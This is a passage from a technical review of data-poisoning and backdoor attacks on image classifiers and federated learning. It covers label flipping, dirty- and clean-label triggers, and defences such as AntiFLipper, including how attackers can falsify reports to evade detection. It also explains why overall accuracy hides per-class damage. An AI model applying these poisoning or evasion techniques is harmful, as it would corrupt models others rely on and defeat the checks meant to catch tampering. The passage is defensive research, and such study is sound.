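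Jebreel and colleagues average results over the last ten rounds to reduce the effect of any single round, and they also report how much source-class accuracy varies during training. In their evenly split CIFAR-10 test, with 40% of participants relabelling dogs as cats, the standard deviation of source-class accuracy rose from 13% of the mean to 26%. All 20 participants trained in every round of that test, so changes in participation cannot explain the swings. Developers who deploy a model from an intermediate round could pick a bad one without noticing, because overall accuracy varies far less.

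### Confusable classes were not the easiest targets

Label flipping can do more damage between two classes that the model rarely confuses than between two that it often confuses. Tolpegin and colleagues chose pairs to test the effect of existing confusion. Their clean model classified 200 dogs as cats, 56 automobiles as trucks and 16 airplanes as birds. Airplanes suffered the largest loss of recall in four of six comparisons, and dogs in the other two. On Fashion-MNIST, relabelling coats as shirts usually did more damage than relabelling shirts as T-shirts, although the clean model mistook shirts for T-shirts more than twice as often as coats for shirts.

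This does not mean that distinct classes are more vulnerable. With 40% malicious participants, airplanes lost 73 points and dogs lost 69.2, but that was all dogs had to lose. The model still recognised some airplanes but no dogs. At 30%, the losses were nearly equal, at 48.3 points for airplanes and 49.5 for dogs. With only three pairs per dataset, the safe conclusion is that the clean model's confusion matrix is a poor guide to which class an attack will hurt most, so a defender has to monitor every class.

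In both datasets, the target class gained the most recall in the pair that the clean model confused most often, and the least in the pair it confused least often. This would be expected if the gain comes from correcting the clean model's mistakes. There are only six pairs, but if the pattern holds, overall accuracy hides the most damage when the two classes look alike.

### How many participants an attacker can control

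*Back to the Drawing Board*, a 2021 critique of poisoning research, objected that the literature assumes unrealistic shares of compromised participants. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to shares of 20% to 50% in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. In their example, the server picks ten of 100 participants at random each round. An attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 to be 99% sure that at least four of the ten (40%) are malicious in a given round.

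When Chen and colleagues reran published attacks under more practical conditions, several stopped working or visibly reduced performance on the ordinary task. They also argue that success in the final round is not enough to judge an attack, a view consistent with the swings described above.

The example in which the model recognises no dogs therefore shows how averages behave, but it doesn't predict what would happen to a keyboard app on millions of phones. The objection is weaker for small federations. If ten hospitals train a model together, one compromised hospital is 10% of the participants, and it may hold most of the cases of some disease.

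### Using per-class accuracy to find the flippers

A server looking for malicious participants will find little sign of flipped labels in a whole parameter update. Jebreel and colleagues had one participant train twice, once with honest labels and once with flipped ones. The directions of the two whole updates differed by only 0.41 degrees, but the angle was 115 degrees for the parameters connected to the source and target outputs alone. Their defence finds the two outputs with the largest changes, groups participants by the parameters connected to those outputs, and discards the group that looks malicious.

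*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) instead has each participant test the current model on its own data before training and report how many examples it has of each class and how many the model got right. If a participant has flipped its labels, the model's correct answers count as errors, so the participant reports low accuracy.

An honest participant with an unusual mix of classes can report low accuracy too. Suppose the model recognises 90% of cars and 60% of cats. A participant whose images are 80% cars will report about 84%, and one whose images are 80% cats about 66%, though neither has done anything wrong. AntiFLipper corrects for this with the share-times-recall identity. The server pools the reports to estimate the model's recall Âₖ on each class, and then computes for every participant

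residual = reported accuracy − Σ πₖ × Âₖ

where πₖ is the share of class k in that participant's data. Both honest participants in the example have a residual of zero. A participant whose residual stays below the others' gradually loses influence on the average, and the server eventually excludes it. As a second check, the server compares the direction of each participant's last-layer update with the median of all of them.

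Rahman and colleagues tested the correction on CIFAR-10, dividing the images very unevenly among 20 participants, all honest. A defence that used the uncorrected accuracies excluded 18.3 of the 20 on average, and the model's accuracy ended at 16.3%. The exclusions cascaded, probably because each one removed data from scarce classes and made the remaining holders of those classes look worse. With the correction, the defence excluded nobody and accuracy was 54.3%, slightly below the 57.6% from plain averaging without any defence.

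With a moderately uneven split and 40% malicious participants, AntiFLipper found every attacker, excluded no honest participant and reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 44.2% for plain averaging. LFighter, the later name for the defence by Jebreel and colleagues, found 46% of the attackers. The comparison puts LFighter at a disadvantage because it looks for one source class and one target class, while these attackers swapped all ten classes in pairs.

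The same choice favors AntiFLipper. An attacker who relabels only dogs changes about a tenth of the labels in an evenly mixed dataset, so its residual would be much smaller than that of an attacker who changes every label. AntiFLipper did catch attackers who flipped a random quarter of their labels, but it took an average of 39 rounds instead of 15. Rahman and colleagues did not test the single-class attack that Tolpegin and colleagues used.

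Attackers can also falsify their reports by testing the model on their original, correct labels. When they did this and the classes were very unevenly spread across participants, the defence found only 1 of 24 attackers over three runs. A few participants then hold most of each class, and if they are malicious, their own reports determine what the server expects for that class, so they appear normal. The correction that protects honest participants with an unusual mix of classes also hides these attackers. Other defences face a similar conflict. *PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) found that a defence that keeps only the updates most similar to each other systematically excluded honest sites with unusual data.

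Although AntiFLipper collects counts for each class, Rahman and colleagues evaluate it only by overall accuracy and an attack success rate computed over all classes. It reduced accuracy by 3.3 points when there was no attack, but their results don't show whether that loss was spread evenly or fell on a few classes. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy on the attacked class separately, and it improved by 43% to 65% after the defence removed malicious and low-quality updates. GShield learns what normal updates look like during an opening phase in which it assumes that nobody is malicious, an assumption that fails if an attacker is present from the start.

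Overall quality measures can also miss damage to a single class in federated image generators. Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, studied models that produce a picture of whichever class the user requests. Flipped labels make the generator respond to requests for one class with images of another. Shah and Ghosh show that this damage grows in proportion to the strength of the poisoning, while the deviation from the correct distribution of images grows with the square of that strength. Halving the strength therefore halves the damage but reduces the deviation to a quarter, which makes the attack hard to detect with quality measures that ignore the requested label.

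## Backdoors and clean accuracy on the target class

In a dirty-label backdoor, unlike plain label flipping, the falsely labelled images carry a trigger. A model can therefore learn the attacker's rule for triggered images and still classify ordinary images as before. Any harm to ordinary images depends on how well the model separates them from triggered ones and on how many clean examples the attack uses up.

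### What a dirty-label backdoor should do

Suppose a training set has 50,000 images in ten equal classes. An attacker picks 5,000 of them (10%) evenly from nine classes, adds a trigger to each and relabels them as the tenth, the target class. That leaves 5,000 untriggered images in the target class and about 4,444 in each of the other nine.

Bayes' rule gives the conclusion that an ideal classifier would reach about an untriggered image x. Let nₜ and nₖ be the numbers of untriggered training images in the target class and in some other class k, and let fₜ(x) and fₖ(x) measure how common images like x are within each class. Then

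ln [P(target | x) / P(k | x)] = ln (nₜ / nₖ) + ln [fₜ(x) / fₖ(x)].

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the target class against class k. If the attacker chose the images at random, only the count term changes, rising from ln(1) = 0 to ln(5,000 / 4,444) = ln(1.125), or about 0.12. In a choice between two classes, a shift this small changes the prediction only for images to which the clean model gave a target probability between 47% and 50%.

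The shift is larger if all the poison comes from one source class, because that class alone loses clean examples:

| Share of training data poisoned | Drawn from | Clean images left in each affected class | Shift towards the target | Answer changes above a clean target probability of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | nine classes | 4,944 | 0.01 | 49.7% |
| 10% | nine classes | 4,444 | 0.12 | 47.1% |
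| 1% | one class | 4,500 | 0.11 | 47.4% |
| 5% | one class | 2,500 | 0.69 | 33.3% |

Poisoning 1% of the data, all from a single source class, therefore affects that class about as much as poisoning 10% of the data spread across all nine non-target classes. The source class also becomes less likely relative to the eight uninvolved classes, so the model can misclassify its images as those classes too. Poisoning 10% of the data from one source class would use up the whole class, leaving no untriggered examples with the correct label. An attacker who ties a backdoor to one group of people concentrates the poison in the same way.

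If this argument is right, borderline images move towards the target class, so recall falls slightly on the classes that supplied the poison and rises slightly on the target class. Precision on the target class also falls, and it can fall by much more than recall on any class, because images from every other class can be misclassified as the target. Suppose a clean model correctly classifies 950 of 1,000 test images in each of ten classes and makes 50 false predictions of each class. If 10 of the correctly classified images in each of the other nine classes move to the target class, recall on those classes falls by one point and overall accuracy by 0.9 points. The target class now has 140 false predictions instead of 50, so its precision drops from 95% to 87%, while its recall stays the same.

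These predictions assume that the trigger is always present in the poisoned training images. Random cropping, for example, can cut a corner trigger out of some of them, and the network then trains on ordinary-looking images with false labels. If the trigger were missing from all of them, the model would train on 10,000 images labelled as the target and 4,444 in each other class. If the extra 5,000 looked like genuine target images, the shift would be ln(2.25), about 0.81, enough to change the prediction to the target class at a clean target probability of 31%.

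That overstates the danger, because the extra images look like the classes they came from. One in nine images of each other class has the target's label. When a model is choosing between the target and one other class, this switches its answer to the target only if the target's probability would have been above 44% with clean data. If all the poisoned images come from a single class, the attack is plain label flipping, which Dahme suspected had happened to the trucks. Poisoning 5% of the data would then put the target's label on half of the source class, and a model that could not detect the trigger could only guess between the two labels for images of that class.

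Some attackers add poisoned copies and keep the originals, as Gu and colleagues did in their experiments on handwritten digits. The number of clean examples in each class then stays the same, and an ideal classifier that detects the trigger doesn't change its predictions on clean inputs. Real networks may still enlarge the region of inputs that they assign to the target class.

### Why clean-label poisoning should hurt the target class

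In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. No other class loses examples, so the shift is now against the target class. If a share α of the target class carries the trigger, the number of untriggered target images falls to (1 − α) of its former value, and the log-odds of the target class change by ln(1 − α). The change is −0.11 when α is 10%, −0.36 at 30% and −1.20 at 70%. At 70%, the model stops recognising untriggered target images to which the clean model gave a target-class probability between 50% and 77%. Recall on the target class should therefore fall, while its precision may rise.

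A backdoor can also keep the network from learning the target class's own features. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) explain in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption* that this happens if too many target images carry the trigger, because the network then relies on it. The attacker wants the network to choose the target class when the trigger is present, but still to recognize the class without it.

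This is likely because the error on a training image is small once the model gives the correct label a high probability. A simple, consistent trigger can produce that high probability early in training, after which the triggered images contribute little to learning the class's own features. The network then has to learn those features mainly from the untriggered images, of which there are fewer. The deletion baseline suggested earlier for label flipping would test whether the trigger does more harm than losing the triggered images would. It does if a model trained without those images recognises the target class better than the poisoned model.

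The problem is specific to clean-label attacks because they must poison a large share of the class. Barni and colleagues report that these attacks need about ten times as many poisoned samples as attacks with false labels. With the trigger equally strong in training and testing, poisoning 20% of the images of the digit 4 made their model classify only 23% of triggered test images from other classes as a 4. Poisoning 30% raised the figure to 67%.

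### Target-class accuracy after clean-label attacks

In their main example, Barni and colleagues added a faint brightness ramp to 30% of the training images of the digit 3. Their confusion matrix for untriggered test digits is close to perfect, including for the 3, the target class. They repeated the attack on the digits 2, 4, 7 and 9 with up to 40% of the class poisoned, and overall clean accuracy stayed above 97%, against 99% for an unpoisoned network. For those four digits, the overall figure is weaker evidence that the target class was unharmed than the matrix is for the 3, because a drop of two points overall could reflect a drop of about 20 points on the target digit.

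In their traffic-sign experiment, which used 16 kinds of German road sign and poisoned 20% of the target class, accuracy on clean images exceeded 95% in each class. No class can therefore have lost more than five points, even if the clean model had been perfect on it. However, classifying road signs and digits is easy, and the target class still had about 800 clean signs or 3,600 clean digits, which is plenty to learn from.

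*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures target-class accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs with 5,000 training and 1,000 test images in each of ten classes. *Narcissus* (2022), which introduces another clean-label attack, reports target-class accuracy as a separate measure, on the grounds that a victim could expose an attack by comparing classes. The table gives the main results from both papers for ResNet-18 networks.

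| Attack | Share of target class poisoned | Target-class accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 10% | 94% → 93% | 93% → 91% |
| Yu and colleagues | 20% | 94% → 92% | 93% → 93% |
| Yu and colleagues, nine triggers | 80% | 94% → 87–89% | 93% → 88–90% |
| *Narcissus* | 0.5% | 93.6% → 94.1% | 95.6% → 95.2% |
| *Narcissus*, smoothed trigger | 8% | 93.6% → 91.3% | 95.6% → 93.2% |
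| Three older triggers tested in *Narcissus* | 70% | 94% → about 85% | not given |

At the doses that the newer attacks need, the target class loses at most two or three percentage points of accuracy, and the rest of the test set often loses as much. Differences this small are hard to tell from variation between training runs. For one trigger and the same 1,000 poisoned images, Yu and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 90% in one place and 92% in another, although each figure is an average of three runs.

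The older triggers, by contrast, succeeded more than 90% of the time only when about 70% of the target class (birds) was poisoned, and accuracy on that class then fell by about nine points. Accuracy on every other class stayed above 89%. This is the clearest evidence that an ordinary backdoor can damage its target class on clean inputs. Overall accuracy would hide most of the damage, because the loss on birds alone lowers it by only 0.9 points.

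Yu and colleagues' largest dose, 4,000 of the 5,000 target images, did less damage. Accuracy on the target class fell by about six points, averaged over nine triggers that ranged from random noise to faint overlays of other photographs. The other nine classes lost about 3.3 points each, by the share-times-recall identity, even though their images were unmodified. Neither the counts nor the lost features explain this loss. The target class still lost more accuracy than the others, but much of the decline was common to all classes.

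Yu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a clean-label backdoor can raise the error on clean inputs. In simplified form it is

clean error ≤ [(4 − 2α) / (1 − α)] × error on the poisoned training set + a term that shrinks as the training set grows,

where α is again the poisoned share of the target class. The proof finds a subset of the poisoned training data that still follows the clean distribution, and applies standard learning theory to that subset. As α grows, the usable subset shrinks and the bound loosens. The multiplier is 4.2 when α is 10% and 12 when it is 80%.

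The bound supports the view that low doses do little harm, but it covers only the average error over all clean inputs. A guarantee for the target class would need a bound on that class's error.

### BadNets class by class

For dirty-label backdoors, Gu and colleagues provide an early table of clean accuracy by class, from their stop-sign attack. Their detector recognised three kinds of US traffic sign, and they planted each of three triggers in a separate model:

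| Class | Clean model | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop (source) | 89.7% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Speed limit (target) | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Warning | 91.0% | 93.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Average | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |

Gu and colleagues note that the backdoored models' average accuracy is comparable to the clean model's, but accuracy on the target class, speed-limit signs, fell by 5.4, 12.0 and 3.6 points with the three triggers. The smallest drop came with the flower trigger, where the average rose slightly because accuracy on warning signs increased.

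The per-class figures appear to be recalls, because their weighted averages match all four reported averages if about 30% of the test signs are stop signs, 23% are speed-limit signs and 47% are warning signs. If they are recalls, the result is puzzling, since under the ideal argument recall should fall slightly on stop signs and not at all on speed-limit signs.

Another attack in the same paper suggests that being the target did not cause the drop. Gu and colleagues also trained a backdoored model to assign triggered signs of every kind to a random wrong class. This attack did not single out speed limits, yet accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 83.2%, about as much as with the yellow square. Speed limits may be the class that loses the most accuracy when training is disturbed in any way. The clean model may also have done unusually well on them by chance, which would make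 all four backdoored models look damaged because they are all compared with it.

Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a clean and a backdoored US model on Swedish road signs, then tested both on clean images. The model built on the backdoored network was more accurate on mandatory signs (69.0% versus 55.3%) but less accurate on warning signs (63.5% versus 68.1%). The backdoor is unlikely to have caused the gain of nearly 14 points on mandatory signs. If training and sampling can produce a change that large, the 12-point loss with the bomb trigger is not reliable evidence of harm either.

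The same paper found much smaller changes on handwritten digits. One attack labeled triggered images of each digit as the next digit, so every class was both a source and a target. No class's error on clean images changed by more than 0.2 points, or about two test images. Error rose by that amount for digit 4 and fell for digit 9. Gu and colleagues also tried all 90 pairs of one source and one target digit, and overall clean error never rose by more than 0.17 points. Even if that whole increase had fallen on one digit, its accuracy would have dropped by less than two points.

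For photographs, *Narcissus* includes dirty-label versions of three attacks for comparison. Accuracy on the target class was 93.6% without poison. With dirty-label poison, it was 93.6% and 93.7% for two attacks that used 25 images, and 93.5% for the third, which used 400. The clean-label versions of the same three triggers scored between 91.3% and 92.3%. This difference is in the predicted direction, but 25 images are only 0.5% of the class, so the change in class counts alone would shift the log-odds by only 0.005. Most of the difference must have some other cause, perhaps chance.

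These comparisons don't measure the false predictions of the target class that a dirty-label backdoor should cause, because "accuracy on the target class" is that class's recall, not its precision.

### Averages over classes

Macro-F1 also largely hides a drop in precision on the target class. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R), and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes. The target's precision is therefore part of only one of the many scores being averaged. In the earlier example, in which precision on the target class fell from 95% to 87%, macro-F1 fell by 0.9 points, the same as accuracy.

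*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* reports clean accuracy and macro-F1 for its digit and clothing classifiers at poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. The attacker stamped a white square on images from classes 1 to 9 and relabelled them as class 0. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point or rose slightly in 16 of the 18 settings, and macro-F1 stayed close to clean accuracy in all 18.

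The 3.3-point loss mentioned earlier was the largest. It came from a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes with straight boundaries, on pictures of clothing at 20% poisoning. The classifier's macro-F1 fell by 3.2 points. Poisoning at that rate removes more than a fifth of the clean examples from each of the nine classes, a shift of 0.25 towards the target.

The images may have contributed. Gu and colleagues had checked that the bottom-right corner, where they put their trigger on handwritten digits, was always dark in clean images, but a garment can extend into that corner. If some clean images already have bright pixels there, a linear model that has learned to associate such pixels with class 0 will misclassify those images as class 0, even though no one has added a trigger. A confusion matrix would show these errors in the column for class 0.

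Accuracy and macro-F1 would match closely even if the errors were concentrated in particular classes, so their match does not rule this out. The test set held only 2,000 images, about 200 per class, and the experiments used a single random seed. At 77% recall, the standard error for one class is about three percentage points, so class-level figures could have shown only large effects.

### Few papers report the classes separately

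Few papers from 2025 and 2026 compare the recall and precision of clean and backdoored models on each class, so a lack of reported harm to any class does not mean that none occurred.

*Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models* (Dridi, Bennaceur and Ben Hassouna, 2026) is an exception. They trained a detector to find five species of mushroom in photographs. Their trigger, a coloured circle on the mushroom, makes the detector label the deadly *Amanita phalloides* as the edible *Russula delica*. On clean photographs, the detector's overall precision fell from 86.4% to 81.7%, with drops of almost 10% for both the source and the target species. Overall recall rose from 91.6% to 95%.

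Lower precision on the target species is the predicted side effect, and it matters here because the detector now labels some clean photographs of other things as an edible mushroom. But the prediction does not cover the drop on the source species. Falling precision with rising recall is also typical of a detector that reports more objects at a given confidence threshold. Raising the backdoored detector's threshold until its recall matched the clean detector's would show whether its precision was still lower. The confusion matrix would then show whether it had mistaken deadly mushrooms, harmless ones or patches of grass for *Russula delica*.

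More often, a paper reports only averages over the classes. Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, planted backdoors in a model that detects voltage faults in a simulated power network. Accuracy on clean data fell from 87% to 84%, and precision, recall and F1 each fell from 88% to 84%. They made each class the target in turn and averaged the results over these runs and several poisoning rates. If each backdoor harmed only its target class, this average would spread the damage evenly over the classes. The type of error matters in this application because a false alarm wastes an engineer's time, while a missed fault goes unrepaired.

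*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) studies backdoors with a single source class, which are expected to concentrate the harm, but still measures clean performance by overall accuracy. It does report a baseline for the attack. A model trained on correct labels classified 6.1% of triggered dog images as "cat" but only 0.1% of triggered truck images as "deer". An attack success rate of 6% would therefore indicate an effect for trucks but not for dogs.

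### Repair can damage the target class

The best recent class-level measurements concern attempted repairs of backdoored models. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in image classifiers, applied six published removal methods, and compared clean accuracy in each class before and after repair. For each method, they kept the version with the highest overall accuracy among those that cut the attack success rate to 10% or less, as a developer without class-level figures might.

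On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, adversarial neuron pruning lowered overall accuracy by 1.9 points and accuracy on the target class by 52 points. The other five methods lowered accuracy on the same class by between 2 and 8 points. Adversarial neuron pruning repairs a model by switching off the units that react most strongly to small disturbances. Some of those units probably helped to recognise both the trigger and the target class, so switching them off removed the backdoor along with much of the model's ability to recognise the class.

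Chance cannot explain the 52-point loss, because the target class was fixed in advance and was the worst-hit class in all three repetitions. Some of the smaller losses in the study are less certain, because the worst of 100 classes will look damaged by chance alone.

Another class usually lost more accuracy than the target class. In 36 of 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method, the target was not the worst-hit class in any repetition. On a set of German traffic signs, the target class lost no accuracy under one of the three attacks after any of the six repairs, while the worst-hit other class lost between 5 and 16 points. A developer who checked only the target class after a repair would miss these losses.

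Song and colleagues measure every loss in accuracy against the backdoored model, since that is the baseline a developer has. Their figures therefore include the harm done by the repair but exclude any harm the backdoor had already done to a class.

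## How backdoors move decision boundaries

When a real network learns a backdoor trigger, it also changes its answers on many other images that are not real photographs, usually assigning more of them to the target class. An ideal classifier could learn the trigger and leave its other answers almost unchanged. Whether the backdoor reduces accuracy on clean inputs depends on where in the input space the answers change.

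### Regions and boundaries

If a model classifies American road signs by their redness and their ratio of height to width, each sign is a point on a graph with redness on the horizontal axis and the ratio on the vertical axis. The points that the model assigns to one class form that class's decision region, and the line where two regions meet is a decision boundary.

Stop signs cluster at the lower right of the sheet and speed-limit signs, which are white and tall, at the upper left. Few real signs fall between them, so the boundary could run almost anywhere through the gap and the model would still classify nearly every real sign correctly.

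Photographs work the same way in more dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Nearly all points in that space look like static, but the model assigns a class to every one.

### The shortcut account

A network trained to classify stop signs with a sticker as speed limit signs has to extend its speed-limit region so close to ordinary stop signs that adding the sticker crosses the boundary. If the poisoned examples come from every class, the target class's region has to come that close to all the other classes. Researchers call this short route to the target class a shortcut.

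Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, measured how small a change can move images from one class to another in a backdoored model. In one experiment, they trained 25 CIFAR-10 models to classify automobiles as trucks when a faint chessboard pattern covered the image. For each pair of classes, they then searched for a small pattern that would move at least 80% of one class's images into the other. They measured a pattern's size as the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. Moving automobiles into the truck class took a pattern of size 0.10 on average, while pairs outside the attack needed 1.24. The chessboard trigger had a size of 1.2, so the truck region had come much closer to the automobiles than the trigger required. The search can miss smaller patterns, but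 that is unlikely to explain a twelvefold gap.

A boundary this close does not necessarily affect clean images, because it is close only in certain directions. Real photographs of automobiles differ in angle, colour and background, but rarely by a pattern of alternating pixels.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) found that patterns other than the original trigger can also send images to the target class. These patterns worked on over 90% of images, even after defences had reduced the original trigger's success to the level of guessing. That alone is weak evidence for a shortcut, since small optimised changes to an image can usually fool an unpoisoned network as well. But Abad and colleagues also found that some patterns optimised only to reach the target class shifted the network's internal features in the same direction as the original trigger did.

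### Regions in Model X-ray

*Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) draws a model's decision regions on the plane that passes through three clean photographs, such as a frog, a ship and a dog. Points between the photographs are blends, like double exposures. Points further out are exaggerated mixtures, such as twice the frog minus the ship. The model classifies a grid of 100 × 100 points on the plane, and each predicted class gets its own colour. The paper uses 20 such planes for every model.

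In backdoored models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), the classes of the three photographs covered less of the plane than in clean models. The target class covered more, in some cases 80% to 90% of the plane.

Su and colleagues tested whether this difference could expose a backdoor by training 20 clean models on each dataset and 20 backdoored models for each of seven attacks. The data-poisoning attacks changed 10% of the training set. In the table, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gives the three photographs' classes a smaller area than a randomly chosen clean model does. A value of 0.5 would mean no difference.

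| Attack | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: AUC | ImageNet-10: clean accuracy | ImageNet-10: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | – | 98.5% | – |
| BadNets | 91.3% | 1.000 | 98.3% | 1.000 |
| SSBA | 90.2% | 1.000 | 98.4% | 0.861 |
| LF | 90.6% | 0.763 | 86.9% | 0.956 |
| BPP | 91.0% | 0.747 | 96.3% | 0.976 |
| TrojanNN | 91.7% | 0.848 | 98.4% | 0.878 |
| LIRA | 64.8% | 1.000 | 94.2% | 1.000 |
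| Blind | 84.5% | 0.885 | 98.2% | 0.935 |

Some of these successes are weak evidence. The LIRA models had lost 28 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so an accuracy check would have exposed the problem, and their strange regions may reflect general damage. The most informative results are for the four attacks that lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points on ImageNet-10 (BadNets, SSBA, TrojanNN and Blind). Their AUCs range from 0.861 to 1.000, so the regions had changed even though average accuracy had barely changed. The lower AUCs in the table are uncertain because there are only 20 models on each side, which gives an AUC of 0.75 a standard error of about 0.08.

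The pattern also has exceptions. Models with the WaNet backdoor, whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, gave the clean classes a larger area than unpoisoned models did. Su and colleagues suggest that WaNet makes models classify clean images more robustly. Their second measure, which tracks how evenly the classes share the plane, missed another attack, Blended. The method also worked less well when the attacker poisoned only 1% of the data, partly because some of the attacks were less effective at that rate.

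Area on these planes is also a poor guide to clean accuracy. The pictures extend far beyond the three photographs, and the triangle between them fills at most about 2% of each picture. Most of the rest is mixtures that no camera would produce. A plane is also a tiny slice of a space with thousands of dimensions. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that the measured distance to a boundary depends on how many dimensions the researcher examines, so a distance measured on a plane can't be taken as the distance in the whole space.

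### Empty space and rare inputs

A backdoor can expand the target class's decision region into space where no real inputs fall, which does not reduce clean accuracy. The region can also expand into space that contains rare but real inputs, which the model then misclassifies.

On the sheet of road signs, faded stop signs lie in the gap between the clusters because they are less red. Suppose a test set has 1,000 signs from each of ten classes, and 20 of the stop signs are faded. If the boundary moves past those 20 and no others, the model misclassifies every faded stop sign, but recall on stop signs falls by only 2 points and overall accuracy by 0.2 points. If the test set had no faded stop signs, even the results for each class would not change.

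*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a theoretical model in which a backdoor moves the decision boundary through real data with little change in overall accuracy. The model has two equally common classes whose inputs follow bell-shaped distributions, and the attacker plants a dirty-label backdoor by poisoning a fraction π of the source class. The paper proves that the loss of clean accuracy grows only with π², because the boundary moves away from one class and towards the other, so the first-order changes in their recall cancel.

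Their formulas give the size of the shift for a linear classifier. If recall is 90% on both classes without poison and the attacker poisons 5% of the source class, then to a first approximation recall falls by 1.8 points on the source class and rises by 1.8 points on the target class. The direction matches the class-count argument in the previous section. The formulas describe two bell-shaped clouds of data, which are far simpler than photographs, but the way the loss and gain cancel in overall accuracy is a good reason not to treat stable accuracy as proof that a boundary did not move.

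Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, argue that the cost in clean accuracy is small wherever real data are sparse. Between the clusters of two classes lies a thin strip that holds few training examples. In this strip, they say, a few falsely labelled examples can move the boundary a long way, because few correct examples pull it back, and the move changes the answer on few clean inputs. In simplified form, their bound is

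share of clean inputs that become wrong ≤ 2νRρ,

where ρ limits how far the poison changes the model's parameters, R limits the size of the features, and ν measures how densely clean inputs crowd near a boundary.

The derivation needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the training loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, which is not true of deep networks, and that each poisoned example acts independently of the others. It also assumes that each example moves the boundary in the attacker's favour on average, which is a large part of what the argument is meant to explain.

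The experiments support the claim more clearly on easy data than on hard data. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of conventional image networks changed by at most 0.3 percentage points when the attacker had data like the victim's, and fell by up to 1.9 points otherwise. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the same kinds of network lost 2.2 to 7.6 points, although Feng and colleagues describe the loss as under 0.5%. Transformers, a newer design, lost at most 1.5 points there.

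Larger losses on TinyImageNet would fit the bound, since more images lie near a boundary when there are many similar classes. But the attack poisoned only 0.01% of the data, or about ten of 100,000 images. Ten images seem unlikely to have caused a 5-point loss on their own, so the clean and poisoned models may also have differed in their training.

Even if the bound held exactly, it would limit only the average loss, as the bound by Yu and colleagues does. The density ν is an average over classes, so a class with five times the average density near the boundary could lose five times as much. Subgroups near a boundary are vulnerable for the same reason. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Su and colleagues report clean accuracy by class.

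A direct test would take the clean images that an unpoisoned model classified correctly by a small margin and count how many a poisoned model assigns to the target class. Researchers could compare that count with the number that switch when they retrain the clean model with a new random seed.

### Spillover to classes the attacker did not choose

The trigger can also spill over to classes the attacker did not choose, so that the model assigns triggered images from those classes to the target class too. Xiang and colleagues call this "collateral damage", but unlike damage to clean inputs, it appears only when the trigger is present.

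The main experiments again used automobiles as the only source class and trucks as the target. The training data combined the 50,000 clean CIFAR-10 training images with 1,000 triggered automobiles labeled "truck". The trigger changed four pixels for 25 classifiers and was a chessboard pattern too faint to see for another 25. On average, the classifiers labeled 97.8% of triggered test automobiles as trucks with the four-pixel trigger and 97.4% with the chessboard pattern.

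Xiang and colleagues then added each model's trigger to the 1,000 clean test images of each of the eight remaining classes and recorded the share that the model classified as trucks. This gave 200 rates for each kind of trigger. They show the rates only as histograms, without naming the classes, and report that many of the classifiers labeled a substantial share of the images from at least one class the attacker had not chosen as trucks.

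In two of the 25 chessboard models, the backdoor detection method found the right target class but named the wrong source class. Both times, the wrongly named class had a spillover rate above 88.4%, so the trigger worked on it nearly as well as on automobiles, the true source class. Sampling error cannot explain rates this high, because the standard error with 1,000 images is at most 1.6 points.

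Ordinary confusion between classes cannot explain this spillover. *L-RED* (2020) counts spillover only when the model assigns significantly more of a class's images to the target class with the trigger than without it. A clean model here gets only 8.5% of all test images wrong, too few for it to have mistaken 88% of an unpoisoned class for trucks.

The backdoor was hard to detect from clean accuracy, which averaged 91.3% and 91.2% in the two groups, compared with 91.5% for 25 clean models. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, these differences of 0.2 and 0.3 points are about 2.4 and 3.5 standard errors, so the backdoor probably reduced accuracy slightly.

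### Why similar classes are caught

The training data contain triggered automobiles labelled as trucks but no triggered ships or frogs with their correct labels. The rules "an automobile with the trigger is a truck" and "anything with the trigger is a truck" therefore fit the data equally well, and the network may learn the broader one.

Xiang and colleagues attribute the uneven spillover to some classes being more similar to the source class than others. If the network has learned to respond to the trigger together with wheels and windscreens, for example, triggered images from other classes with similar features will land in the truck region too. Another explanation, from *L-RED*, is that the network may learn the trigger independently of the source class. *L-RED* also found that two unchosen classes suffered more than the rest.

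Similarity would also matter under the second explanation, but it would be similarity to the target class. If the trigger adds 8 points to any image's "truck" score, an automobile whose own class leads "truck" by 6 points is classified as a truck, and so is a ship whose class leads by 7. A frog whose class leads by 12 is still classified as a frog, because the trigger moves all three images equally far and the frog started further from the boundary.

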